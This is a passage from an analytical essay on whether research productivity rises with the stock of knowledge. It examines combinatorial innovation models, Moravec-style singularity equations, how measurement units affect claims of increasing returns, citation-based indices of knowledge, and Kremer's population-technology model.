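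The long plateau followed by a sudden rise resembles estimates of world output over two thousand years, but many processes produce that shape. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), which analyses a random version of the equation, acknowledges that an ordinary model without combinations would give a similar curve if the rate of innovation had risen for other reasons over 100 to 200 years.

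A more basic problem is that the equation leaves out the number of inventors. Every combination has a chance of producing an invention at every step, even when there are 10^38 combinations. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions they can generate and test, but leave it for later work. With such a limit, the model would be subject to Weitzman's testing constraint.

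The equation also counts the same combinations again at each step. Cortês and colleagues correct this for the case in which every combination succeeds, and the sequence becomes 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10^17, which is hardly less explosive. The repetition matters more when α is small. Ten objects make 1,013 combinations of two or more, and at an α of 0.0001 these yield a new object about once in ten steps, but only because failed combinations are tried again at every step. If each combination were tried only once, the process would most likely stop at ten objects. People do retry failed ideas, sometimes successfully, but a theory that relies on this should explain why a combination that failed before would eventually work.

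Other changes make less difference, because the explosion usually still happens. If each extra object in a combination cuts its chance of success a hundredfold, the explosion from two objects takes 144 steps instead of 5. Some versions allow combinations of at most four objects, which turns the exponential into a power form with φ near 4 but still gives a singularity in continuous time. The disappearance of old objects also rarely matters unless it destroys the whole collection. For example, with two objects and an α of 0.01, the explosion takes 85 steps if nothing disappears and 504 steps if 0.499 per cent of the collection disappears at each step. At 1 per cent, the collection dies out.

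Cortês and colleagues also add innovation from single objects, such as a new model of an existing toy. The collection then grows exponentially, by 1 per cent a step in their example, until it reaches about 17 objects around step 210 and explodes. They note that the exponential phase gives essentially no warning of the explosion.

### What better prediction would change

The limited-access model of Agrawal and colleagues, in which a researcher can reach q^m ideas, allows for both the explosion and its absence. Its general formula, with 2^(q^m) as the number of combinations, is

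w = c · [(2^(q^m))^θ − 1] / θ

The parameter θ measures how well researchers exploit a larger number of combinations. As θ approaches 0, the formula becomes the power form with φ equal to m. One interpretation of this limit is that researchers search locally, changing one element of a known combination at a time, so the number of things to try rises only in proportion to what they know. When θ is positive, they can find good combinations further away.

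The table shows productivity when c is 1 and m is ½.

| Stock | Ideas within reach | θ = 0 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 13.9 | 30 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 27.7 | 150 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 55.5 | 2,550 |

Each row has four times the knowledge stock of the row above. When θ is 0, productivity doubles from one row to the next. When θ is 0.1, it triples, then rises fivefold, then seventeenfold, and returns become increasing at a stock of about 530. When θ is 0.01, returns become increasing at a stock of about 53,000. Any fixed positive θ eventually makes the growth rate rise without limit.

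Teams show the same effect. With a stock of 400 and a θ of 0.1, two researchers who work separately produce 30 each. If they work together and their knowledge doesn't overlap, they can reach 40 ideas and produce 150. If θ is 0, working together doesn't increase their output.

Agrawal and colleagues use the model to study the effects of artificial intelligence. AI that improves literature search raises m. If the research workforce grows by 1 per cent a year and there is no duplication, raising m from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the long-run growth of knowledge from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year. Systems that predict which molecules will make good drugs, or what a genetic change will do in a cell, raise θ instead. When the stock of knowledge is 400, raising θ from 0 to 0.1 more than doubles productivity immediately.

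They assume that θ then falls back towards 0 as knowledge grows, so long-run growth returns to its old rate. They argue that complexity eventually overwhelms any method of prediction. Just 266 ideas have about as many subsets as there are atoms in the observable universe. They also say the assumption is appealing because it avoids unbounded growth.

A good predictor doesn't have to inspect every combination, so the size of the search space does not settle the question. But a constant θ of 0.1 requires discoveries to roughly double every time a researcher gains access to ten more ideas, however many they already have. That would be hard for any method of prediction to sustain, so a temporary rise in θ is easier to believe than a permanent one. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) remark in *AI in Science* that explosive growth is "trivial to produce" in models of combinatorial search. There they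 consider only linear productivity and divide research into four stages, from generating questions to testing, any of which can hold back the rest.

### Knowledge that improves the instruments of thought

A separate argument for increasing returns is that knowledge makes thinking faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec put this into equations, which Sandberg compares with similar models in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Let X be the stock of knowledge and V the speed of computers, and suppose V = e^X, so each additional unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor.

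If a fixed number of people do research without help from computers, dX/dt = 1. Knowledge then grows in a straight line and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's Law. If computers do the research, dX/dt = V = e^X, which is the exponential form and leads to a singularity. Moravec also added the two together:

dX/dt = 1 + e^X

Suppose that people without help from computers would double computer speed every two years. Ten years before the singularity, computers contribute only 3 per cent as much to research as people do. They contribute a third as much four years before it, and as much as people two years before it. So for most of its history, this process looks like steady human progress.

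Whether productivity has risen here depends partly on whether computers count as tools or as researchers, though the resulting curve is the same either way. If they are tools, the people who use them have exponentially rising productivity. Counting them as researchers instead makes productivity constant per unit of computer speed, with a research workforce that grows exponentially with knowledge.

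V = e^X is a strong assumption, because Moore's Law took a rapidly growing research effort, with a φ of about 0.8. Correcting for this doesn't remove the singularity by itself, because the combined exponent is still 1.8 if research input rises in proportion to computer speed. The exponent falls to 1 or below only if doubling computer speed raises effective research input by no more than about 15 per cent. That is quite possible if most of the delay in chip development comes from building factories and making test chips.

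Moravec thought V = e^X was too optimistic and tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. Many of these still gave a singularity, though q·log q did not. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that an exponent above 1 is hard to justify. He argued that a network of n people is worth about log n to each of them, since doubling the number of internet users does not double its value to any one user. The total value is then n·log n, which leads to double exponential growth. In another of Kurzweil's models, knowledge grows in proportion to both itself and computing resources, which grow exponentially regardless of knowledge. Sandberg replies that if those resources depended on knowledge at all, the model would produce a singularity.

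Sandberg also covers a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which a fixed annual budget buys machines as capable as human computer scientists. Computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the combined number of people and machines. If it initially doubles every four years and the first year's budget adds as many machines as there were people in the original community, the model reaches infinity in between four and five years. With a hundredth of that budget, it takes a little over 21 years. The singularity comes from the growing number of machine researchers, since improvement per researcher stays proportional to the level already reached.

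### What has to be scarce

The argument from pairs fails if tests are scarce and stay expensive. If knowledge also makes tests cheaper, productivity depends on how fast their cost falls. It is linear if each doubling of the stock of knowledge halves the cost of a test, because a researcher can then run twice as many, and quadratic if each doubling cuts the cost to a quarter. Drug companies show how hard it is to sustain such falls in cost across a whole field. Teng notes that their screening methods can assess up to millions of molecules, but the few that survive still have to go through clinical trials, so trials remain the scarce resource even when screening is cheap.

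The argument from subsets fails if outstanding combinations are scarce enough, even if testing takes no resources. With an exponential tail, a researcher who could judge every combination would still have constant productivity. Where outstanding combinations are more plentiful, the argument can still fail if researchers have no way to find them, which corresponds to θ falling to 0 in Agrawal and colleagues' model.

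In the argument from better instruments, the scarce resource is anything that faster thinking does not speed up. Suppose a result takes a year of thinking and a week of experiment, and each addition to knowledge equal to the starting stock halves the thinking time but leaves the experiment unchanged. A researcher starts at just under one result a year and can never exceed 52. Productivity still rises faster than knowledge while the stock grows from about 1.5 to 9 times its starting level, when the researcher produces 43 results a year. At 5 times the starting level, the elasticity of productivity is about 2.6, higher than in the quadratic form.

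## Does the answer depend on how knowledge is measured?

Suppose ten programmers work on a chess program and raise its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, by 99 points every year. Each programmer adds 9.9 points a year, so their productivity is constant. Progress can also be measured by efficiency, because a stronger program needs less computing power to play at a given level. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues convert a gain of E Elo points into an efficiency gain of exp(E/143), so 99 points doubles efficiency. The program's efficiency then rises from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 over three years, and each programmer adds twice as much every year as the year before. By this measure, the same work gives productivity proportional to the stock of knowledge, which is the linear form.

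The rating here is a logarithm of efficiency. More generally, let A be any measure of knowledge and let x = ln A. When x rises by 0.01, A rises by about 1 per cent, so

dA/dt = A · dx/dt

Productivity in units of A is therefore A times productivity in units of x, which changes the form of w as follows.

| Productivity in x = ln A | The same productivity in A | Growth of A with a fixed workforce |
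|---|---|---|
| Constant, c | c·A (linear) | exponential |
| Square root, c·√x | c·A·√(ln A) | faster than exponential, always finite |
| Linear, c·x | c·A·ln A | doubly exponential, always finite |
| Quadratic, c·x² | c·A·(ln A)² | infinite at a definite date |
| Exponential, c·exp(a·x) | c·A^(1+a) | infinite at a definite date |

If a is 1 in the last row, exponential productivity in x is equivalent to quadratic productivity in A. Both forms could therefore describe chess programming correctly, the exponential form when knowledge is measured by ratings and the quadratic form when it is measured by efficiency.

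Proportional productivity in A equals productivity in x. Returns to A are therefore increasing whenever productivity in x rises with x, while returns to x are increasing only if productivity rises by a larger percentage than x does. In the square-root row, doubling x raises productivity in x by only 41 per cent, so returns to x are decreasing, but returns to A are increasing. A claim of "increasing returns to knowledge" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the unit in which knowledge is measured.

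Some changes of unit have a milder effect on φ. The number of transistors that fit on a chip rises with the square of how finely a manufacturer can draw lines. If φ is 0.8 for the transistor count, it is 0.6 for the fineness of the lines. In general, replacing A by A^k divides 1 − φ by k, which changes φ but never moves it from one side of 1 to the other.

### What a change of unit leaves alone

Getting from one state of knowledge to another takes the same number of person-years whether knowledge is measured by x or A. In the equation dA/w = N·dt, switching from x to A multiplies both the increase in knowledge and the productivity by A, so the factor cancels. Researchers therefore reach any given state on the same date either way.

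Changing the measure of knowledge therefore preserves a singularity and its date, as long as the new measure goes to infinity when the old one does. In the worked example with 100 researchers, the quadratic stock reached 10 in year 90 and 100 in year 99, while the exponential stock reached 3.30 and 5.61. The exponential figures are 1 plus the natural logarithms of the quadratic ones. This is why the two forms had their singularities in the same year, and why the exponential stock was still so small shortly before then.

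A stock measured in a unit with an upper limit cannot become infinite. Suppose the quadratic stock, q, is the efficiency of a program, and describe the same program by the share of its original computation that programmers have eliminated, 1 − 1/q. That share rises by exactly one percentage point a year, so productivity is constant in this unit. In year 100 the share reaches 100 per cent, and both units then describe a program that runs without any computation, which is impossible.

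The opposite mistake is to create an infinity by choosing an awkward unit. If students make steadily fewer errors in an exam until they make none, the number of correct answers per error becomes infinite, but they have only mastered the exam. Before taking a singularity seriously, one should ask what an infinite value of the unit would mean.

One could even measure knowledge by the person-years it took to produce, and then productivity would always be exactly 1. A suitable change of unit can turn any form of w that never reaches infinity into any other such form, and any form that does reach it into any other that does. Only the division between the two groups is independent of the unit. Estimates of φ are still useful, but each applies only to the unit used to measure knowledge.

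### Patents, articles, books and bytes

Dolgonosov fitted one function to four different measures of the world's knowledge:

w = w₀·(1 + h·q)^ε

Here w₀ is productivity when there is no knowledge, and 1/h is the stock at which existing knowledge starts to make a large difference. The exponent ε equals the knowledge exponent φ only when q is much larger than 1/h. At smaller stocks, the elasticity of productivity is ε·h·q/(1 + h·q), which is less than ε. For articles and books, h was so large in the best fit that the function reduced to the pure power form.

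| | Patents | Articles | Book titles, 30 countries | Information storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1985–2020 | 2000–2018 | 1950–1996 | 1986–2007 |
| ε | 1 | 0.758 | 0.581 | 1 |
| Rise in stock | 4.9-fold | 2.7-fold | 3.3-fold | 113-fold |
| Rise in productivity | 2.7-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.0-fold | 63-fold |
| Elasticity, start to end | 0.44 to 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| R² | 0.9991 | 0.9997 | 0.9977 | 0.9963 |

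R² is the share of the variation in the data that the fitted curve accounts for. Productivity rose in every case, but by less than the stock did.

The storage figures mostly measure things other than research. Dolgonosov notes that photographs, films and repeated copies fill most of the world's memory, and that patents, articles and books occupy about a millionth of it. The series also combines analogue and digital storage. The digital share rose from 0.8 per cent in 1986 to 94 per cent in 2007, and digital storage alone grew about 13,000-fold. An elasticity near 1 for the total reflects how fast manufacturers replaced tape and film with digital devices.

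Dolgonosov dates the end of roughly constant productivity, and the start of what he calls the information society, to the year when the stock reached 1/h, which was 1983 for storage and 1989 for patents. The power form has no such threshold, so for articles and books he uses the number of person-years needed to double the starting stock at the starting productivity. This gives 2016 for articles and 1982 for books.

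These dates are weak evidence for a turning point. Only the book series has data from before the 1980s, and the curve fitted to it shows that productivity had already risen by more than 60 per cent between 1950 and 1982. For articles and books, the calculation also counts person-years only from the first year of the data, so a series that began later would give a later date. The power form that fits the article and book series has no period of constant productivity.

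Dolgonosov allowed ε to vary only between 0 and 1, reasoning that an average researcher uses a very limited amount of knowledge and citing the textbook restriction on φ. With ε at most 1, the elasticity cannot exceed 1, so the study could not have found increasing returns in any data. Two of the four fits gave ε = 1 exactly, as one would expect if a higher exponent fitted better.

A higher exponent might have changed the conclusion about patents. An exponential form that matches the fitted productivity in 1985 and 2020 has an elasticity that rises from 0.25 to 1.24 over that period, with increasing returns once the stock passes about 63 million patents. Dolgonosov derives the exponential form but reports no fit of it, so the study doesn't show whether it describes the years in between better or worse than the straight line.

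**Population as research input.** Dolgonosov assumes that researchers make up a constant share of the population and expects national deviations to even out across the world. But if the share rises everywhere, patents per person rise even when patents per researcher do not. If the share doubled between 1985 and 2020, the 2.7-fold rise in patents per person would be a rise of about a third per researcher, and the average elasticity over the period would fall from 0.62 to 0.19.

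Erdil and colleagues point out that a change in intellectual property rules can also alter the number of patent filings without any change in research.

To calculate an elasticity, we need to know how much knowledge existed when the data began. Dolgonosov had no direct figures for the starting stocks of patents, articles or books. He fitted yearly publications as a function of world GDP, and GDP as a function of population, then extended both curves back to 1900 and added up the implied output. This gives about 20 million articles by 2000. Researchers published another 34 million by 2018.

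The elasticity is very sensitive to that estimate. If the stock in 2000 had been 30 million, it would have grown only 2.1-fold for the same rise in productivity, and the elasticity would be 1. The elasticity would be 1.23 with a stock of 40 million and 0.51 with 10 million. For patents and books, the starting stock would have to be a little more than twice the estimate to bring the average elasticity to 1. Errors of that size are quite possible in a reconstruction that infers decades of publishing from population.

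The R² above 0.99 is weaker support than it appears because the study fits running totals, which are smooth because each year's figure includes all the earlier ones. Dolgonosov acknowledges that yearly book production departs a good deal from its trend and that adding up the years smooths this out. Suppose a stock grows exactly exponentially to 2.7 times its original size, which is roughly how much the stock of articles grew. A straight line, which would mean constant productivity, still fits it with an R² of 0.984. For storage, the study fits a function with three adjustable parameters to only four data points.

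The world published two to three times as much per person at the end of each period as at the beginning, and this finding remains fairly solid. The exponents are much less certain, and the study provides no evidence for or against increasing returns.

### Measuring knowledge by the structure of citations

A count of papers gives a routine result the same weight as a breakthrough. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying knowledge from the perspective of information structurization*, proposed an alternative that uses the pattern of citations. Their Knowledge Quantification Index is Shannon entropy minus structural entropy. Shannon entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify a paper in an unorganised collection. Structural entropy is the average number needed when the citation network can be used to narrow the search. In their example, the entropies are 2 bits and 1.5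 bits, so the index is 0.5 bits, which they interpret as the disorder that knowledge has removed.

To calculate it, one first gives each paper a volume, V. This is the number of citations it receives plus a share of the volume of every paper that cites it. A paper that cites d others divides its own volume equally among them. An artificial root stands above all papers that cite nothing. Each link from a cited paper, with volume V_p, to a citing paper, with volume V, then contributes

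(V / (d·W)) · log₂(d·V_p / V)

where W is the total volume of the network. The index is the sum over all links.

In a network of three papers, the index is 0.39 if the second and third both cite the first. If the third cites the second instead, the index is 0.72, because the second paper then has a descendant too. An uncited paper has zero volume and contributes nothing directly to the index.

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, applied the index to 213 million publications and 7.6 million American patents. The calculations start in 1920 for publications and 1990 for patents because earlier citations were too sparse. They fitted a straight line and an exponential to the first 70 per cent of each series and tested the forecasts on the rest. The number of publications grew exponentially, but the index grew almost linearly for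 both publications and patents. They found the same in 19 disciplines and 292 narrower subjects. The slope often changed, though, at what they call inflection points, which were more likely when a field had produced a highly disruptive paper.

If the index rises by the same amount every year while the number of researchers doubles every 16 years, each researcher's contribution halves every 16 years. Productivity then falls exponentially as the index rises, which is eventually a steeper decline than the power form gives for any negative φ. Kang and colleagues similarly conclude that producing knowledge is far harder than producing papers.

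### Is the straight line a property of knowledge or of the index?

Entropy is a logarithmic measure, and the logarithm of anything that grows exponentially rises linearly. A simple network shows how this affects the index. Suppose two new papers cite each paper of the previous generation, so each generation is twice as large as the last. After ten generations of citing there are 2,047 papers and the index is 8.6. After twenty there are about 2.1 million papers and the index is 18.6. The number of papers has grown about a thousandfold, while the index has risen by 10, or almost exactly 1 per generation. The index would rise in the same way whatever the papers were about, even if they had no content.

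In an earlier preprint of the same study, *Knowledge does not explode but increases linearly over time* (2023), Wang, Kang and colleagues ran a more general test. They generated random networks in which the number of nodes grew exponentially, and the index rose linearly in two of the three standard types they tried. They took this as a sign that linear growth is a universal pattern in real networks. But the random networks contained no knowledge, so a more natural reading is that the index rises linearly in exponentially growing networks whether or not they contain any. The main text of the 2024 version omits this test.

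The logarithm cannot be the whole explanation, because the structure of citations also matters. The number of patents grew much more slowly than the number of publications, yet the index for patents also rose linearly. In the third type of random network, which can be highly regular, the index rose much faster than linearly. For publications, however, the linear rise is close to what one would expect from the growth of the network alone.

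Wang and colleagues checked the index by showing that it ranks prize winners highly. It placed all the economics Nobel laureates in their data in the top thousandth of authors, while the h-index, a common measure based on citations, placed only 52 per cent of them there. This supports using the index to compare researchers, but it doesn't show that an increase from 10 to 11 represents as much new knowledge as an increase from 9 to 10, which a claim of linear growth requires. They also acknowledge that the index ignores the value of each citation and puts recent papers at a disadvantage.

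The inflection points also weaken the claim, because straight segments can closely follow an accelerating curve if the slope rises at each one. Xiangyi Meng, a physicist who was not involved in the study, said in Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024) that growth is more likely to follow a "near-linear polynomial pattern". Kang and colleagues also point to the declining disruptiveness of papers, measured by whether later work cites a paper without citing its references, but *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes that decline to artefacts in the data.

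Kang and colleagues offer one check that does not use citations. For 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960, they measured the time from formulation to proof and found no significant trend. But this check can miss changes in the rate of discovery. If mathematicians proved twice as many conjectures each year and the average time to proof stayed the same, it would show no change. Their list has 10 conjectures proved in the 1990s and 19 in the 2000s. It also omits conjectures that are still open or turned out to be false.

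### Other counts of the same literature

*Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) measures a field's breadth by counting the different phrases in samples of article titles, without using citations or entropy. The samples came from physics, astronomy and biomedicine, and each contained 10,000 phrases. Titles in a field that covers more topics should repeat fewer phrases. Publications rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold over the periods studied, while breadth grew only by a factor of a few. Breadth also did not always follow the number of papers. American physics journals published a fifth as many papers during the Second World War without any loss of breadth, and breadth grew fastest in the 1970s, when the number of papers stayed constant.

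*Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) reports the same contrast for computational linguistics. These results are independent signs that the range of topics grows much more slowly than the literature. However, these counts measure the breadth of research in a given year, so a topic that researchers have settled and stopped studying drops out even though the knowledge remains. The measure also can't grow exponentially for long, because 10,000 phrases can contain at most 10,000 different ones.

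Zhang (2022), in *Growth Rates of Knowledge*, compares several counts, with t as time:

| Measure | Approximate growth |
|---|---|
| Academic papers | slightly slower than exponential |
| English Wikipedia articles since 2006 | t / ln t |
| Categories in Wikipedia's academic subjects | t |
| All Wikipedia categories | t·ln t |
| Fields of study in a database of papers | t·ln t |

Wikipedia followed yet another pattern in its first years, growing roughly as t³ while editors could import material from existing sources. Zhang regards Wikipedia as the better guide to knowledge because its editors are selective. But an encyclopedia's growth can slow because it has caught up with what is already known, even if research has not slowed.

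### Choosing between X, log X and exp X

Erdil and colleagues offer a practical rule for choosing a scale. The economists' equation suits a measure of progress if exponentially growing research input should eventually make that measure grow exponentially too. Given some record of performance X, the rule works as follows:

- If exponentially growing input makes X rise in a straight line, use exp X. Elo ratings are the standard example.
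- If it makes X itself rise exponentially, use X. This is the case for the number of transistors on a chip.
- If it makes X rise doubly exponentially, use log X. An example is the number of possible recipes, 2ⁿ, when the number of ingredients, n, grows exponentially.

By this rule, the citation index for publications requires an exponential transformation, because it rose linearly while the literature, and presumably the number of researchers, grew exponentially. The transformed index would have grown at a steady percentage rate, so the supposed conflict between linear growth in knowledge and exponential growth in technology may only be a difference in measurement scale.

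Exp(X/C) satisfies the rule for any positive constant C, but φ depends on C. Suppose φ is 0.5 when C is 143. If C were twice as large, the new measure would be the square root of the old one, and φ would be 0. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues could set C using the developers' measurements of how much a given speed-up adds to the program's rating. Nobody has a similar conversion for the citation index, so taking its exponential does not determine φ.

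More seriously, the rule cannot be used to test for increasing returns. If research input grows at a steady rate n and the chosen measure grows at a steady rate g, the semi-endogenous formula gives 1 − φ = λn/g. Because λ, n and g are all positive, φ must be below 1. A researcher who picks a scale because it makes steady input growth produce steady progress has therefore already ruled out increasing returns on that scale. Once one accepts the equation, the rule helps estimate how strongly progress responds to research, and Erdil and colleagues use it that way.

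Testing for increasing returns requires a unit of knowledge chosen for reasons other than the shape of the curve. The best candidates measure something of practical use. Doubling a program's efficiency halves the computing power needed for the same job, and doubling TFP lets an economy produce twice as much from the same labour and capital. One can then test whether a given research effort raises the measure by a growing percentage, and a positive result has a practical meaning.

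Even these units are hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues report that estimates of Chinese TFP growth after 1978 range from roughly zero to 3.6 per cent a year, depending on which GDP series is used. In software, a new algorithm may save far more computing power on large problems than on small ones, so any single efficiency figure for a field is an average over a chosen set of problems.

The unit matters again when knowledge feeds back into the number of researchers, because φ and γ must be measured in the same unit. In the earlier example, φ = 0.5, λ = 1 and γ = 0.75 gave a combined exponent of 1.25 and a singularity. If knowledge is measured by the square of the original unit, φ becomes 0.75 and γ becomes 0.375. The combined exponent is then 1.125, still above 1, and the singularity comes in the same year. But an analyst who took φ from a study that used the first unit and γ from a study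 that used the second would add 0.5 to 0.375, get 0.875, and wrongly conclude that growth must slow down.

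## Did knowledge show increasing returns before the twentieth century?

World population growth sped up for thousands of years. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) compiles estimates in which the population took about 6,000 years to double from 4 million in 10,000 BCE, and less than 40 years to double from 2.5 billion in 1950. For most of this time, technology limited how many people the land could feed, so faster population growth suggests that knowledge was growing faster too. That could mean φ was above 1, but the feedback between people and knowledge can produce the same acceleration with φ well below 1.

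### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from a contrast between people and other animals. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting its members. The three engineers let the growth rate rise as a power of population, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

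N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically a hyperbola.

The curve reaches infinity late in 2026, and the paper's full title gives the date as Friday, 13 November. The exact day was a joke, since the stated error was plus or minus five and a half years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

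When the day came, the world had about 8.3 billion people. But the formula had worked for longer than one might expect. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion, and the actual population was 5.3 billion. Only after that did it become badly wrong. For 2010 it gives almost 11 billion, and the actual population was about 7 billion.

The formula contains no variable for knowledge. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people had always developed the technology to feed themselves, but they didn't model how.

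### Kremer's model

Kremer's model, which Korotayev later simplified, has two halves: technology limits population, and population produces technology. Output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A · p^α

More people on the same land produce less each, so income per person, A·p^(α−1), falls as population rises. Kremer assumes that population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, and in the simplest version it adjusts at once. Income then stays at that level, and every improvement in technology turns into more people:

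p ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

The exponent 1 − α is land's share of output, which Kremer puts at about a third. Population is then proportional to the cube of technology, A, so doubling A allows eight times as many people.

Ashraf and Galor (2011) found support for this half of the model. In the years 1, 1000 and 1500, places with better technology had denser populations, but technology had no significant effect on income per person.

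In the other half, each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and productivity is linear (φ = 1). The growth rate of technology is then g·p, where g measures research productivity per person. Putting the halves together gives

growth rate of population = g·p / (1−α)

This is von Foerster's relationship, now with a reason behind it.

To test it, Kremer regressed the growth rate of population, in per cent a year, on its level in billions. If technology advanced at a pace unrelated to population, the coefficient should be zero. The estimate from 37 observations was 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026 and an R² of 0.92. The constant was almost exactly zero, as the model predicts. The table compares the fitted line with some of the observations. Actual growth is the average from each date to the next in Kremer's data.

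| Year | Population (millions) | Growth on the fitted line | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.02% | 0.14% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The line puts the growth rate for 1000 BCE several times too low, but that hardly affects R², because all ancient growth rates were tiny compared with modern ones. Most of the R² of 0.92 comes from the last two centuries. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the coefficient barely changed, at 0.504, but R² fell to 0.62.

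### Regions that lost contact

Kremer's other test uses a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small nearby Flinders Island. From then on, people in each place had to rely almost entirely on their own inventions. If all the regions began with similar technology and equally dense populations, the larger ones had more inventors and should have moved ahead technologically.

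By 1500, among five regions separated by sea, the larger ones had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania ranked fourth. Its people lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and the means of making fire, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island ranked last, and its last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance of the five regions falling into this order would be 1 in 120.

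Kremer also calculated how many people each region should have had, after choosing g to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts little growth in Australia and Tasmania, but its predicted population for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure. It also needs a value of g about six times as high as the regression estimate. Kremer suggests several reasons, including an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BCE and differences in land quality.

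The comparison is good evidence that the number of people affects technological progress, because isolated regions with the same starting knowledge would otherwise have advanced at the same speed. Five regions are a very small sample, though, and a large landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate as well as more inventors.

### Why the acceleration does not reveal φ

As with Korotayev's version, a good fit doesn't show that productivity was linear. In the fuller equation, with population standing in for the number of researchers, technology grows at the rate c·p^λ·A^(φ−1). Since A is proportional to the cube root of p, population grows at a rate proportional to p^B, where

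B = λ − (1−φ)/3

The population record can therefore reveal B, but not φ and λ separately. A value of B = 1, as in von Foerster's hyperbola, is consistent with any of these pairs:

| Knowledge exponent φ | Input exponent λ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 |

In the last row population has no effect on technology at all. Knowledge accelerates by itself, and population merely follows.

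With constant productivity and λ = 1, B is two-thirds, so population growth still rises with population, but less steeply. Kremer finds that constant productivity gives a B of 0.9 if capital is added to the model and land's share is a tenth. Only very good data could distinguish 0.9 from 1.

The data are not that good. Kremer estimated B in four ways, with and without weighting and with samples ending in 1960 or 1980. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) later refitted the population history by a different method and got an estimate about half the size of one of Kremer's. With land's share at a third, the estimates imply the following values of φ.

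| Estimate of B | φ if λ = 1 | φ if λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 (Kremer, unweighted, to 1980) | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 1.22 (Kremer, weighted, to 1960) | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 1.03 (Kremer, weighted, to 1980) | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.91 (Kremer, unweighted, to 1960) | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| about 0.5 (Roodman) | −0.5 | 1.0 |

An error in B produces an error three times as large in φ, or ten times as large if land's share is a tenth. The estimates are therefore consistent with anything from falling productivity to strongly increasing returns.

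If people in the past often duplicated one another's inventions, as isolated villages must have done, λ was below 1, and the same population history requires a higher φ (right-hand column). Kremer instead argues on other grounds that φ cannot exceed 1, and infers that λ must have been about 1 or higher. This is also possible, because larger populations allow more specialisation and closer intellectual contact, and offer inventors a larger market.

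To get single values for φ and λ, Kremer assumes that in the modern period technology grows by 2 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent in the economies that do most of the research. He also assumes that both have settled on the steady path of semi-endogenous theory, so λ/(1−φ) must equal 2. Combined with B = 1, this gives φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumed growth of research input. If research input has grown by 2 per cent a year instead of 1, because a rising share of people do research, the same calculation gives φ = −0.5 and λ = 1.5. The estimate also assumes that φ was the same in the Stone Age as in the 1980s, and the steady-growth formula it uses can only give values of φ below 1.

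### Kremer's case against φ above 1

Kremer's argument against increasing returns relies on recent growth rates. With a constant population, the growth rate of technology, G, changes each year by

(φ−1)·G²

If φ is above 1, growth must keep rising by larger and larger steps. Kremer points out that this did not happen in the twentieth century. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5 per cent a year to 2 per cent over the nineteenth century, so a larger rise in the twentieth would have taken it above 3.5 per cent.

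Kremer's limit of 3.5 per cent rules out values of φ above about 1.2 if technology was growing by 2 per cent a year in 1900 and the number of researchers then stayed constant. Under those assumptions, growth would have reached 2.5 per cent by 2000 with φ at 1.1 and 4 per cent with φ at 1.25, while technology would have become infinite with φ at 1.5. The number of researchers in fact rose a great deal, which should have raised growth further, so the true limit on φ is lower. The argument is convincing for the twentieth century as a whole.

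It applies to earlier centuries only if φ has not changed. Kremer admits that φ could have been about 4 until recently and then fallen below 1, but he thinks this is less plausible than a model in which research needs people. He also doubts that one innovation has become less likely to lead to another, because systematic science has increasingly replaced tinkering.

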